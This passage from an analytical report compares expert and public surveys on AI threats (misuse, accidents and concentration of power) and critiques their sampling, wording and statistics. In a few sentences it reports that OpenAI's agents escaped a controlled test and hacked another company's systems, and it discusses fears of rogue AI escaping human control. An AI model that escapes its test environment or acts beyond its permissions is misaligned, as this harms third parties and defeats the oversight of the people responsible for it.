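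The title *Safety Takes a Back Seat* adapts a phrase from one respondent's written prediction that safety would keep losing out to rapid deployment. The survey also asked all respondents how to balance speed and safety, and their answers were much more evenly divided than the title might suggest: 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29 percent favoured speed.

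Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list several limits besides the convenience sample. All respondents were based in the United States, so the results probably don't describe officials elsewhere. The 16 people who answered in interviews may have given more respectable answers than they would have alone, though the researchers doubt that this changed the totals. IST showed everyone the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. The number of respondents also varied by question, and the percentages for nuclear or biological weapons come from small groups who chose to answer those sections.

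### The MIT-led Delphi study

The 272 experts in the Delphi study came from 37 countries. Saeri and colleagues recruited them by emailing people in a database compiled from conferences, publications and referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, publishing a self-nomination form, and approaching people through professional networks. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI safety or policy work, or three substantive publications on AI governance and risk.

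The panel looks very different from IST's. Of the 227 experts who gave their type of organisation, 102 worked at universities and only 12 for a government. Of the experts who gave their region, 79 percent came from North America or Europe.

The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, an AI-generated summary appeared above the other experts' comments, and the software pre-filled each expert's answers from the previous round. Pre-filling saved the experts time but also made it easiest to leave a rating unchanged. 214 experts finished all three rounds.

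Saeri and colleagues asked about the 24 risks in two ways. In one, all the experts could choose up to three risks that most concerned them "about causing harm over the next 5 years". Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization with 23.5 percent and disinformation and influence with 22.1 percent. Loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a common set of facts, and dangerous capabilities each drew 21.6 percent.

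These percentages seem to be based on about 213 answers rather than 272. For example, 46 out of 213 is 21.6 percent, but no whole number of people out of 272 gives that figure. If that is right, 57 experts chose weapons and cyberattacks, 50 chose power centralization and 47 chose disinformation. Power centralization came second by three people, so it is safer to call it one of five leading concerns than to say it ranked second.

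For severity, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. If p₁ to p₅ are the resulting probabilities, the expected severity is

severity = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

An expert who gave the five levels 10, 10, 30, 30 and 20 points would therefore score the risk at 3.4, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were and once assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest severity.

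| Risk | Expected severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Chosen as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
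| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% | Outside the top five |

The severity scores are so close that their order means little. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but their ranges are wide, from 12.1 to 24.8 percent for power centralization and from 15.1 to 27.5 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralization was one of five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 percent with mitigations. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

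In this study, the experts could take "catastrophe" to mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or an unquantified outcome such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some harms, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that every year. A loss of $50 billion now falls into a gap between "severe", which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues also admit that permanent authoritarian rule may be as bad as 100 million deaths rather than one million. If it is, the scale understates the worst outcomes of concentrated power, because it gives them the same top score of five as much smaller disasters.

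The low threshold helps explain why the AI specialists look so much more alarmed than the practitioners. The specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone at 21 percent within five years, on average. Only 26 percent of IST's respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of any kind of AI catastrophe by 2050, but IST defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 million people. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the specialists' survey but not in IST's.

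### Why the AI specialists' two orderings differ

The experts' concerns match their severity ratings for weapons and power, but not for some other risks. Overreliance on AI systems and their unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems, was rated as severe as the highest-rated risks but was not among the top five concerns.

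The severity ratings and the top concerns came from different groups of people. Experts rated severity only in areas they said they knew about, and 80 claimed the expertise to rate power centralization and 68 to rate competitive dynamics. Everyone could choose from all 24 risks when naming top concerns. Someone who studies biased hiring software may worry about people depending too much on chatbots because of news stories, without ever rating the severity of that risk. Saeri and colleagues suggest this kind of salience as one cause.

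They also suggest that experts may weigh things the severity scale doesn't capture. The scale ranges from minor losses to millions of deaths, so a harm that affects nearly everyone slightly scores low, yet an expert may reasonably care about it more than about a remote disaster. By contrast, a race between AI companies may make every other risk worse, which justifies a high severity rating, but an expert who has only three picks may prefer to name the disasters themselves.

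The top concerns are closer than the severity ratings to what a threat poll usually reports, because the whole panel answered and each respondent had to choose. The severity ratings have the advantage of coming from people who claim to know the subject, although Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own field. Power and weapons rank high on both measures, which is stronger evidence of concern about them than either ranking alone.

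The study has other limits. Its experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues consider their averages broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows a tenfold difference. Each category is also broad. Weapons and cyberattacks, for example, includes both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot. Experts disagreed more about power centralization than about risks such as cybercrime, where they could base their estimates on past damage. Men outnumbered women on the panel by more than two to one, though that is common in AI.

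### How experts get into a sample

The definition of an expert affects who is selected. Requiring two years' work on AI risk excludes people with casual opinions, but also people who looked at the subject, decided that the danger was exaggerated and moved to other work. All but three of the 272 MIT panellists met that requirement. Under IST's broader definition, experience in any field of national security could qualify, but its contacts still led mostly to officials who work on AI.

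The way experts are invited also affects who ends up in a sample. Snowball sampling works well for finding people in a closed profession, but it tends to find people who know and agree with one another. The MIT panel also included self-nominated experts, who, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, may be more concerned about AI than other experts. The researchers could track responses only from the 826 people they had emailed or whom colleagues had nominated. Of these, 163 completed the survey, which suggests that around two in five panellists came through the self-nomination form or other outreach.

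Then people decide whether to reply. About 32 percent of those whom IST invited completed its survey, and 20 percent of those whose replies the MIT team could track. If r is the share who replied, A is the result among them, and B is the result that the others would have given, the result for everyone invited would be

r × A + (1 − r) × B

In the IST survey, 32 percent of the 350 people invited took part, and 72 percent of those who did put misuse in their top three. Nobody knows how many of the other 239 would have done the same. If half of them would have, the figure for all 350 would be 57 percent. It could be as low as 23 percent if none of them would have, or as high as 91 percent if all of them would have.

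Such extremes are unlikely, and misuse led the next threat by 21 points, so it probably ranks first among all the people IST invited. The order of the other threats is much less certain. In the foreword to the IST report, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that the sample size was meant to ensure that respondents were "not overly biased in either direction". A larger sample can't ensure this, because B would still be unknown.

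Respondents also select themselves by choosing which sections of the questionnaire to answer. Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser at Johns Hopkins University, was surprised at how many of IST's weapons experts agreed on the biological risk. Of those who answered that section, 33 percent thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons development, and 37 percent expected it to do so within two or three years. According to Mauro, Hopkins said she finds less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. If she is right, a poll of biologists could produce a different answer about the same threat than a poll of security experts.

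The two expert communities also overlap. Tkeshelashvili, the lead author of the IST survey, is one of the MIT study's listed authors, many of whom served on its panel. One person can't shift an average, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the MIT result as a sign that AI experts share the practitioners' concerns about information. That agreement is weaker evidence if members of the two groups attend the same meetings and read the same papers.

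Pollsters can reduce these problems without a census of experts. They could list the holders of certain posts, such as the directors of particular offices, and invite a random selection. They could also put one question to everyone who declines the survey, such as "How worried are you about AI?", to find out whether these people are less worried than those who take part. Neither survey reports doing this.

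### Why power ranks high in only one survey

The two groups' backgrounds may explain part of the gap in their views on concentration of power. People who have spent a career watching foreign governments are used to looking for threats abroad, and many of IST's respondents have worked for an institution that could itself gain too much power. University researchers have less reason to see the US government as the thing to protect. One result in the IST survey fits this explanation. When asked which uses of AI should be off limits, 96 percent of respondents said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, while putting mass surveillance off limits drew the least support, at 52 percent.

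But 52 percent is still a majority, and the same people wrote the answers about dependence on industry. The practitioners had some concern about concentrated power. Perhaps they had no reason to mention it when asked about threats to national security.

The questions themselves probably matter more. If IST didn't offer concentration of power as an option, that would explain its absence from the results. Even if it did, IST asked about threats to US national security, whereas Saeri and colleagues asked about harm in general. Their panel judged AI users to be extremely vulnerable to power centralization, but agreed that the national security sector, which in that study means the armed forces, was extremely vulnerable to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks. An AI specialist could therefore consistently have chosen concentration of power in the MIT study and left it out of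 IST's ranking.

The lists also divided the threats differently. IST put biological and cyber weapons together under adversarial misuse, which made that option very broad. The MIT list split misuse into three risks: weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation, and fraud. Experts could choose more than one of these, so adding the shares could count some experts twice. The share who chose weapons or disinformation is between 26.8 percent, if everyone who chose disinformation also chose weapons, and 48.9 percent, if nobody chose both. Misuse as a whole could thus be far ahead of power in the MIT study too, although power benefited from a broad label that also covers inequality.

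Time span explains the least of the gap. Concentrating power usually takes longer than launching a cyberattack, so a short time span should make it look less urgent. The MIT panel considered only the next five years and still ranked concentration of power near the top. IST's published account of its ranking question gives no time span, although other questions in the survey covered the next ten years or the period up to 2050. A difference in time span could explain the gap only if the practitioners took the question to be about current threats.

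The timing of the two surveys may also have affected their results. The MIT panel finished in November 2025. IST's survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing, as Tkeshelashvili pointed out at the launch, and closed just before the incidents of July 2026 came to light. News about AI and cybersecurity may have led practitioners to give more weight to misuse. However, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons was also recent, and should have made them more likely to think of concentration of power.

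A pollster could separate these explanations by giving practitioners and AI specialists the same list of threats, including "a company or government gaining power that nobody can check". A random half of each group would choose the greatest threats to national security, and the other half the greatest threats to society. The difference would come from who was polled if practitioners ranked power low in both versions, and from the wording of the question if both groups ranked it higher when asked about society.

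## Asking the public about misuse and accidents

When pollsters make Americans choose, more fear people using AI to do harm than AI doing harm by itself. These polls treat accidents narrowly, as AI going rogue. But when Americans describe the dangers in their own words, their most common complaint is that AI gets things wrong.

### Humans or agents

The most direct comparison is still Quinnipiac's September 2026 question, on which 52 percent chose humans using AI, 33 percent chose autonomous agents, and 2 percent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

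Testing the lead takes the wider margin for the difference between two shares of one sample:

margin for the gap = 1.96 × √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of respondents. The formula adds the variances of the two shares, each p(1 − p)/n, and then adds 2p₁p₂/n because each person can give only one answer. A sample with too many people who chose the humans will tend to have too few who chose the agents, and both errors widen the gap. The three terms simplify to the expression under the root.

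With shares of 0.52 and 0.33, the top of the fraction is 0.85 − 0.0361, or 0.8139, and the margin for the gap is 5.1 points before the design effect. A simple random sample of 1,202 people would have a margin of 2.8 points for a single answer, so Quinnipiac's 3.5 is about 1.24 times as wide. The difference is almost certainly the design effect, which the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) explicitly included in July when it gave a margin of 4.1 points for 963 registered voters. Multiplying 5.1 by 1.24 gives an adjusted margin of 6.3 points. The 19-point lead is three times that, and allowing only for sampling error, the true lead would be between about 13 and 25 points.

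The 12 percent who offered no opinion could affect the result more than sampling error could. If all of them had chosen the agents, which is an extreme assumption, the humans would have led by 52 to 45, and that seven-point lead would be about as large as its margin of error. If they had divided as everyone else did, about 61 percent would have chosen the humans and 39 percent the agents.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans worry "much more" about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans. But the poll question was a forced choice, which doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels, so the results don't justify the word "much".

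The two options also overlap. A criminal could tell an autonomous agent to steal money and let it choose the victims. An army could deliberately send out weapons that pick their own targets. In both cases, humans are using AI to do harm and autonomous agents are carrying it out, so respondents thinking of these dangers could reasonably have chosen either option. Nobody knows how many respondents had them in mind or which option they chose.

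The poll's timing probably led more people to choose agents. Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Earlier in September, a researcher at Anthropic had publicly resigned over the fear that AI might wipe out humanity. The Straits Times reported that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Humans still led by 19 points in the Quinnipiac poll. The lead might have been larger in a quieter month, although stories about hacking may also remind people of human hackers.

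### Worry about both

YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September 2026, a week before Quinnipiac's interviews, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Respondents did not have to choose between the two dangers.

The two polls put the dangers in the same order, even though Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers and YouGov used an opt-in panel. Because these methods have different weaknesses, they are unlikely to have produced the same order by mistake.

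One-third of Quinnipiac's respondents chose the agents, while more than half of the CBS News respondents worried about AI harming people on its own. These results are compatible. More than half of the CBS News respondents worried about each danger, so some must have worried about both, and Quinnipiac's question required people like them to name only the greater worry. The 33 percent is therefore not the share of Americans who fear rogue AI, and it doesn't show that the other two-thirds are relaxed about it.

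An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 gives another reason not to read the forced choice that way. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed about human control, but Republicans were more likely to prioritize competing with China.

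Keeping AI under human control can mean several things, though. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who responded to the poll, brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to kill everyone, but said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Others may have thought of doctors or judges deferring to software. AP-NORC's question shows that people want humans in charge, but not what they think would happen otherwise.

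The Reuters/Ipsos poll is even less informative about causes. In it, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. That harm could come from a terrorist using a company's model or from the model itself misbehaving, so campaigners on either danger could quote the figure, but not as a measure of concern about that danger alone.

### Attacks by foreign governments

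Polls expressly about national security have mostly asked about deliberate harm from abroad. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (7 October 2025) covered a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 87 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, including 43 percent who thought it very likely. Before the 2026 midterm elections, CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reported that a large portion of Americans believed other countries could use AI models to harm humans.

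The 87 percent figure comes from a question that was easy to agree with. It covered twenty years, "somewhat likely" counted as agreement, and people have different ideas of what an attack is. Someone who expected a foreign intelligence service to send voters fake videos could say yes, and so could someone who expected a swarm of drones. A respondent might also think such attacks very likely but not very serious.

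The same survey asked whether advancing AI would make national security risks better or worse. Thirty-seven percent said better, 41 percent worse and 15 percent neutral, while 8 percent didn't know. Vigers and Lall describe Americans as split, which is fair given the four-point difference. A simple random sample would need about 1,900 people for that difference to exceed its margin of error, and the design effect would raise that number.

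Since 87 percent expect an attack and 37 percent expect AI to improve security, at least 24 percent must expect both, if the same people answered both questions. The two expectations are compatible. An enemy may attack with AI and fail because American defences also use it, or AI may help the armed forces in so many other ways that the country ends up safer despite the attacks.

Expecting a foreign attack was common across demographic groups, but groups differed on whether AI would make security risks worse. Adults under 40, women, Democrats and people who don't use AI were more pessimistic than people aged 65 and over, men, Republicans and AI users. The sharpest divide was between people under 30 and those 65 or older. Answers about a foreign attack may depend mainly on what people think of foreign governments, and answers about security risks on what they think of AI. If so, the 87 percent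 partly reflects distrust of other countries, and a poll about hostile governments using some other new technology might have produced a high figure too.

Morning Consult had asked a similar question in a poll of just over 2,000 registered voters for the advocacy group ARI from 13 to 15 February 2025. MacKenzie reports in *Poll*, ARI's announcement of the results, that 76 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States. The margin of error was 2 points.

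ARI's question drew 11 points less agreement than Gallup's, even though its wording was broader. "Foreign actors" includes terrorists and criminal gangs as well as governments, and "harm" includes more than attacks. The most likely reason is that Gallup's question covered a 20-year span, while ARI's announcement mentions no period, so some voters may have thought only of the next few years. The samples also differed, with Gallup reporting on adults and Morning Consult on registered voters.

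ARI had a cause to promote. The week before it published the results, it held a panel on the theft of American AI models by foreign rivals, and its announcement called on Congress to do more about biological and chemical threats. This doesn't make the 76 percent wrong, and Gallup's higher figure suggests that ARI did not have to push people towards the answer. But neither ARI's result nor Gallup's 87 percent shows that Americans consider misuse the greater threat to national security, because both figures measure belief in foreign misuse and not in accidents.

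### What people raise unprompted

Civiqs, an online polling company, asked Americans "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and had them type their answers, so they were not limited to a pollster's options. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) analyses 4,565 replies from a survey that ran from April to August 2025. The company used AI to help sort the replies into 11 categories, and its staff reviewed the result. It counted each person once, under the concern they expressed most strongly. The third column of the table, which is not from Civiqs, classifies the concerns by whether anyone intended the harm.

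| Main concern | Share | Did anyone intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes and false output | 21% | Mostly no |
| Malicious use by bad actors | 14% | Yes |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% | Unclear |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% | No, but nothing fails either |
| Jobs and economic effects | 9% | Unclear |
| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% | Mostly yes |
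| AI becoming autonomous | 8% | No |
| Privacy and data security | 7% | Unclear |
| Bias | 7% | Unclear |
| Environmental impact | 2% | No, but nothing fails either |
| Cheating and effects on education | 1% | Unclear |

Malicious use and deepfakes together account for 22 percent. Accidental harm accounts for 29 percent, counting both mistakes and the 8 percent for AI becoming autonomous. The other 49 percent named something that fits neither description well, such as weak regulation or lost jobs. If mistakes are left out, misuse leads accidental harm by nearly three to one, which agrees with the order in the Quinnipiac and CBS News polls.

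The lead for accidents is fragile because it depends on how Civiqs sorted the answers about false information. Most people in that category complained that AI invents facts and states them confidently, but one wrote that it is "too easy to spread misinformation and totally false information", which could refer to propagandists. If one in six people in the category meant deliberate deception, the totals for accidents and misuse would be equal. On the other hand, some people in the deepfake category disliked not knowing whether a picture was real and weren't thinking of fraud.

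The wording also explains some of the difference from Quinnipiac. Civiqs asked in what ways AI is "unsafe", which invites people to think of a faulty product. Quinnipiac asked about harm "to humanity", which suggests a catastrophe, and few people would expect one from a chatbot that makes up a citation. The Civiqs answers also predate the agent incidents of summer 2026, so autonomous AI might get more than 8 percent now. Civiqs' result is good evidence that ordinary error is on people's minds, but much weaker evidence that they see it as a threat to the country.

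In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold 1,184 conversations of up to 12 questions with members of its American panel. The interviewer asked them to imagine speaking to the leaders of the biggest AI companies, then followed up on their answers. YouGov sorted the conversations into 13 themes, and each could count under several. The most common theme was everyday use, in 63 percent of interviews, followed by whether the information from AI is accurate and unbiased. Work and the economy came up in 29 percent, and long-term existential risk in 20 percent.

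The interviews probably left out many of the people who most dislike AI, since participants had to be willing to chat with an AI interviewer. YouGov says that the participants don't represent the nation. The prompt also encouraged people to make requests of companies, which may be why the themes read more like customer feedback than a list of threats. Accuracy still ranked high, as it did in the Civiqs replies.

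The interviews are less useful for comparing misuse with accidents, because YouGov's themes combine the two. Its "misuse and harm prevention" theme covers crime and threats to security, but the quote illustrating it, from a woman over 55, is about protecting children who consult AI agents and about "deceptive or inaccurate responses". A chatbot that gives a child bad advice is malfunctioning, even if nobody is misusing it. The theme of long-term existential risk includes AI escaping human control, AI being used as a weapon and shifts in power, so all three threats that national security polls try to separate could have contributed to the 20 percent.

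YouGov called misuse the most emotionally charged topic, but its scores for how positive people sounded and how engaged they were don't support this. Misuse scored 3.1 out of 10 for sentiment, while existential risk scored 2.5, the lowest of any theme. Misuse scored 7.5 out of 10 for engagement, below the 7.7 for AI's effects on relationships and skills. The scores better support the conclusion that misuse and existential risk both upset the people who raised them. The one in five people who brought up existential risk returned to it nearly six times per conversation on average.

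YouGov's British results differ from its American ones on at least one point. In the United Kingdom, a theme similar to creativity, art and intellectual property was the most engaging and drew the most negative sentiment, whereas Americans mentioned creative work less than any other theme. This difference has little to do with security, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the American findings to other countries. The same caution applies to Gallup's question, since people elsewhere would have different foreign governments in mind, perhaps including the United States.

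### The accidents that polls leave out

Quinnipiac and CBS News both present unintended harm as an AI system acting on its own, which is close to loss of control. But a system can also do harm while following its instructions as well as it can, for instance by mistaking a civilian lorry for a missile launcher or shutting down a power station because of a faulty sensor reading. Quinnipiac's question has no suitable answer for respondents who fear this kind of accident, and some of them may have chosen the humans because humans built the system or relied on it too much.

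A few surveys come closer. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey dated July 2026 found that 69.5 percent of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7 percent expected valuable ones. At least a fifth must have expected both. Some respondents may agree with any gloomy statement, but that can't explain all of the 69.5 percent, because only 39.7 percent at least somewhat agreed that AI would "allow us to control nature in ways that humans shouldn't". Still, people can expect some harmful side effect without fearing a disaster, and most would probably expect one from a new medicine too. The question also didn't ask people to compare unintended harm with misuse.

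Gallup asked whether AI would improve or reduce the quality of five areas of military operations. More people expected AI to improve "the safe and efficient use of military weapons" than to reduce it. Respondents were also more positive than negative about detecting threats and analysing intelligence, but more evenly split on strategy and selecting personnel. In each area, between 20 and 32 percent didn't know. The weapons question is hard to interpret because a respondent who expected AI to make weapons more efficient but less safe would have had no good answer.

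Other polls don't specify the cause of the harm. In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 percent saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems", the highest share for any risk listed in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Some 62 percent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. The hacking item, as reported, doesn't identify who is behind the attack. Respondents may have pictured a Russian spy with an AI tool, or an agent that broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did, so the result doesn't show whether the leading worry in this poll was misuse or accidents.

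Accidents are easy to describe in plain words. In August 2025 the Program for Public Consultation (2025), which briefs respondents on an issue before asking their views, told them of a concern that AI programs "might unintentionally cause harm or be misused". This sentence introduced questions about regulation, and respondents did not have to compare the two dangers. But a pollster could easily make accidental harm and misuse separate answer options, and add AI acting outside its instructions as a third.

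The missing option matters especially for national security. For example, the practitioners who answered IST's nuclear questions feared that a false warning could lead someone to use a nuclear weapon by mistake. That scenario involves neither a malicious user nor a rogue agent, so a member of the public with the same fear could not have expressed it in either the Quinnipiac or the CBS News poll.

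## Asking the public about concentration of power

Concentration of power is the hardest of the three threats to poll, because a gradual shift in who controls what is harder for respondents to picture than a criminal or a crash. Pollsters often leave it off their lists of threats. When they include it, some respondents may think of an AI company, others of the US government or China.

People rarely think of owners when they think of AI. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, the top answer was chatbots, at 29 percent. Another 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, and only 1 percent named technology companies. Someone who pictures a chatbot can easily imagine it giving wrong answers or helping a fraudster. It takes more thought to consider the company that runs the chatbot, and then to imagine that the government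 can no longer control that company.

People can also fear power held by AI itself rather than by other people. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69 percent of 1,509 American adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans". This fear is closer to loss of control than to concentration of power. A pollster who shortened concentration of power to "AI gaining too much power" would probably count many of these people by mistake.

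### Missing from the list

Poll respondents can't choose a threat that the list omits, and the published percentages don't show the omission. According to the Los Angeles Times, the AP-NORC poll of October 2026 asked how important six aims were for the US government: keeping AI under human control, protecting workers, limiting environmental harm, growing the economy, promoting innovation and competing with China. The six did not include preventing a few companies or officials from gaining too much power. Concentration of power was also missing from the five risks that The Pulse of NH reported from the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll: hacking, job losses, people losing the ability to make their own decisions, economic inequality and human extinction.

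The ABC poll did not ask about concentration of power. The closest option was inequality, which 54 percent called a high risk, and some of those respondents may have been thinking of powerful companies rather than the gap between rich and poor. Leaving out concentration of power can therefore hide concern about it and inflate the figure for inequality.

People also seldom bring up concentrated power when they answer open questions, which give them no list to choose from. Civiqs sorted people's reasons for calling AI unsafe into 11 categories. None is about concentrated power, and the closest, lack of control and regulation, accounted for 12 percent. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 American adults, whose most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation. YouGov's AI-led interviews were an exception, with "governance, regulation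 and power" emerging as a theme, but the opening prompt about the leaders of AI companies had already led people to think of a powerful actor.

Most people say the threat worries them when a pollster lists it. In March 2025 YouGov gave Americans 15 possible concerns about AI, and 74 percent were concerned about it concentrating power in technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The poll, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sampled 1,132 adult citizens and had a margin of error of 4 points. Many of those concerned may not feel strongly about it. Concentration of power was not among the five concerns YouGov singled out, about which roughly half of Americans or more were "very concerned". Those ranged from deepfakes at 58 percent to job losses and the manipulation of behaviour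 at 48 percent each.

Neither the few mentions in the open answers nor the 74 percent shows the true level of fear. An open question records only what comes to mind first, while a listed item also counts people who had never considered the threat until they read it. For comparing threats, listing all three is the smaller error, because the comparison is unfair if respondents can tick two threats but have to think of the third themselves.

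### Two items about power

Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, ran the study that comes closest to separating the kinds of power people fear. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that 403 Americans, recruited through the site's own platform, Positly, took part in October 2025. They rated 16 concerns, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). A commenter on the LessWrong post that announced the study, *What concerns people about AI*, listed the average ratings for the top five concerns.

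| Concern | Average score, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| AI misinformation, including deepfakes | 3.20 |
| AI used for scams or to manipulate individuals | 3.11 |
| AI used for authoritarian control | 3.05 |
| AI elimination of jobs | 2.80 |
| Concentration of power caused by AI | 2.74 |

Travis M. separates the top three concerns, the third of which is authoritarian control, from the rest. These three scored clearly higher than the bottom 12, while job losses overlapped with them. Concentration of power therefore belongs to the broad middle group, and the 0.06 points between it and job losses mean little. Authoritarian control scored 0.31 points higher than concentration of power, the same gap as if 31 of every 100 participants had rated it one step higher and everyone else had rated the two the same. The 95 percent confidence intervals of the two items don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be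 due to chance.

The participants were volunteers, and 74 percent said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI, so their scores don't represent the country. The comparison between the two items is more reliable than the scores, because the same people rated both.

It is unclear whether the items on authoritarian control and concentration of power measure two fears or one. The short definition of authoritarian control was the use of AI by "regimes or powerful entities" for pervasive surveillance, manipulation and suppression of freedoms. Concentration of power was defined as the risk that a few individuals, corporations or governments could gain "disproportionate control over society" by monopolising advanced AI. A government that kept the best AI for itself and used it to silence its opponents would fit both definitions, as would a company that did the same, since it would count as a powerful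 entity.

If the questions measure the same fear, their wording produced the gap in responses. "Authoritarian" and "suppression" already imply wrongdoing, whereas "monopolizing" sounds like a business term.

If there are two fears, authoritarian control is about what rulers do to people, and concentration of power is about the position that would allow them to do it. A person could dread surveillance by a regime that nobody has been able to challenge for decades, where AI makes its rule harsher without concentrating much new power. Another person could accept a very powerful AI company as long as it behaved well. The longer descriptions, which a random 203 of the participants read in addition to the short definitions, fit this distinction. For authoritarian control, they read about a man who was arrested after facial recognition picked him out in a Chinese stadium. For concentration of power,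 they had to imagine a company with a workforce of a billion AIs.

These examples probably did not cause the gap. People who read the longer descriptions scored only 0.14 points higher on average than people who read the short definitions, a difference that could easily be chance. However, this average covers all the concerns, so a vivid example could still have raised the score for one concern but not another.

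Correlations could in principle help show whether two items measure the same fear, because people who rate one wording of a fear highly should rate another wording of it highly too. But nearly all the concerns in the study were correlated. The average correlation between any two of the 16 was 0.48 (0 means no relation and 1 means the answers move exactly in step), and one underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation. This factor looks like general worry about AI, so two items about power could correlate well simply because worried people worry about everything, including plagiarism and poor-quality AI videos.

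A better test would subtract each participant's average across all 16 concerns from their score on each item. If the people who scored authoritarian control well above their own average did the same for concentration of power, the two items would mostly measure one fear. Travis M. reports no such test.

He reports that more conservative participants were slightly less worried about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination. Neither item about power was correlated that strongly with politics. This suggests that fear of concentrated power is more than concern about inequality. A public survey that copied the MIT-led expert study's category, which combines power with inequality, would mix a partisan issue with one that was not partisan in this sample.

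The two items most likely measure related but separate fears, and an unknown part of the gap between them is due to wording. Anyone using the study to rank threats still has to choose which items to count, and that choice changes the rank even though the public's answers stay the same. If only "concentration of power" counts, the threat comes fifth of 16. If authoritarian control counts as well, as it should when AI gives a government lasting control, the threat comes third, just behind two forms of misuse.

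The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Participants who rated concerns by how often they expected to encounter them would rank scams first, while those who thought about the worst outcome might agree with the LessWrong commenter, who would have reversed the order of the top five. To the commenter, scams and deepfakes seemed to do small harm to many people, while the harm from concentrated power and mass unemployment would be broad, deep and nearly impossible to prevent.

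A larger survey that compared risks directly found little difference between them. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI" and judged whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop it. "Massive concentration of wealth and power" drew 63 percent, and all six risks scored between 59 and 64 percent. For "superhuman AI", concentration of power "in whoever creates technology" drew 65 percent, and the six risks ranged from 61 to 66. The survey shows that most people accept concentrated power as an objection to advanced AI, but with a margin of error of 2.2 points for each figure, it can't show that they find it more serious than extinction, which scored 66.

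### Big Tech or big government

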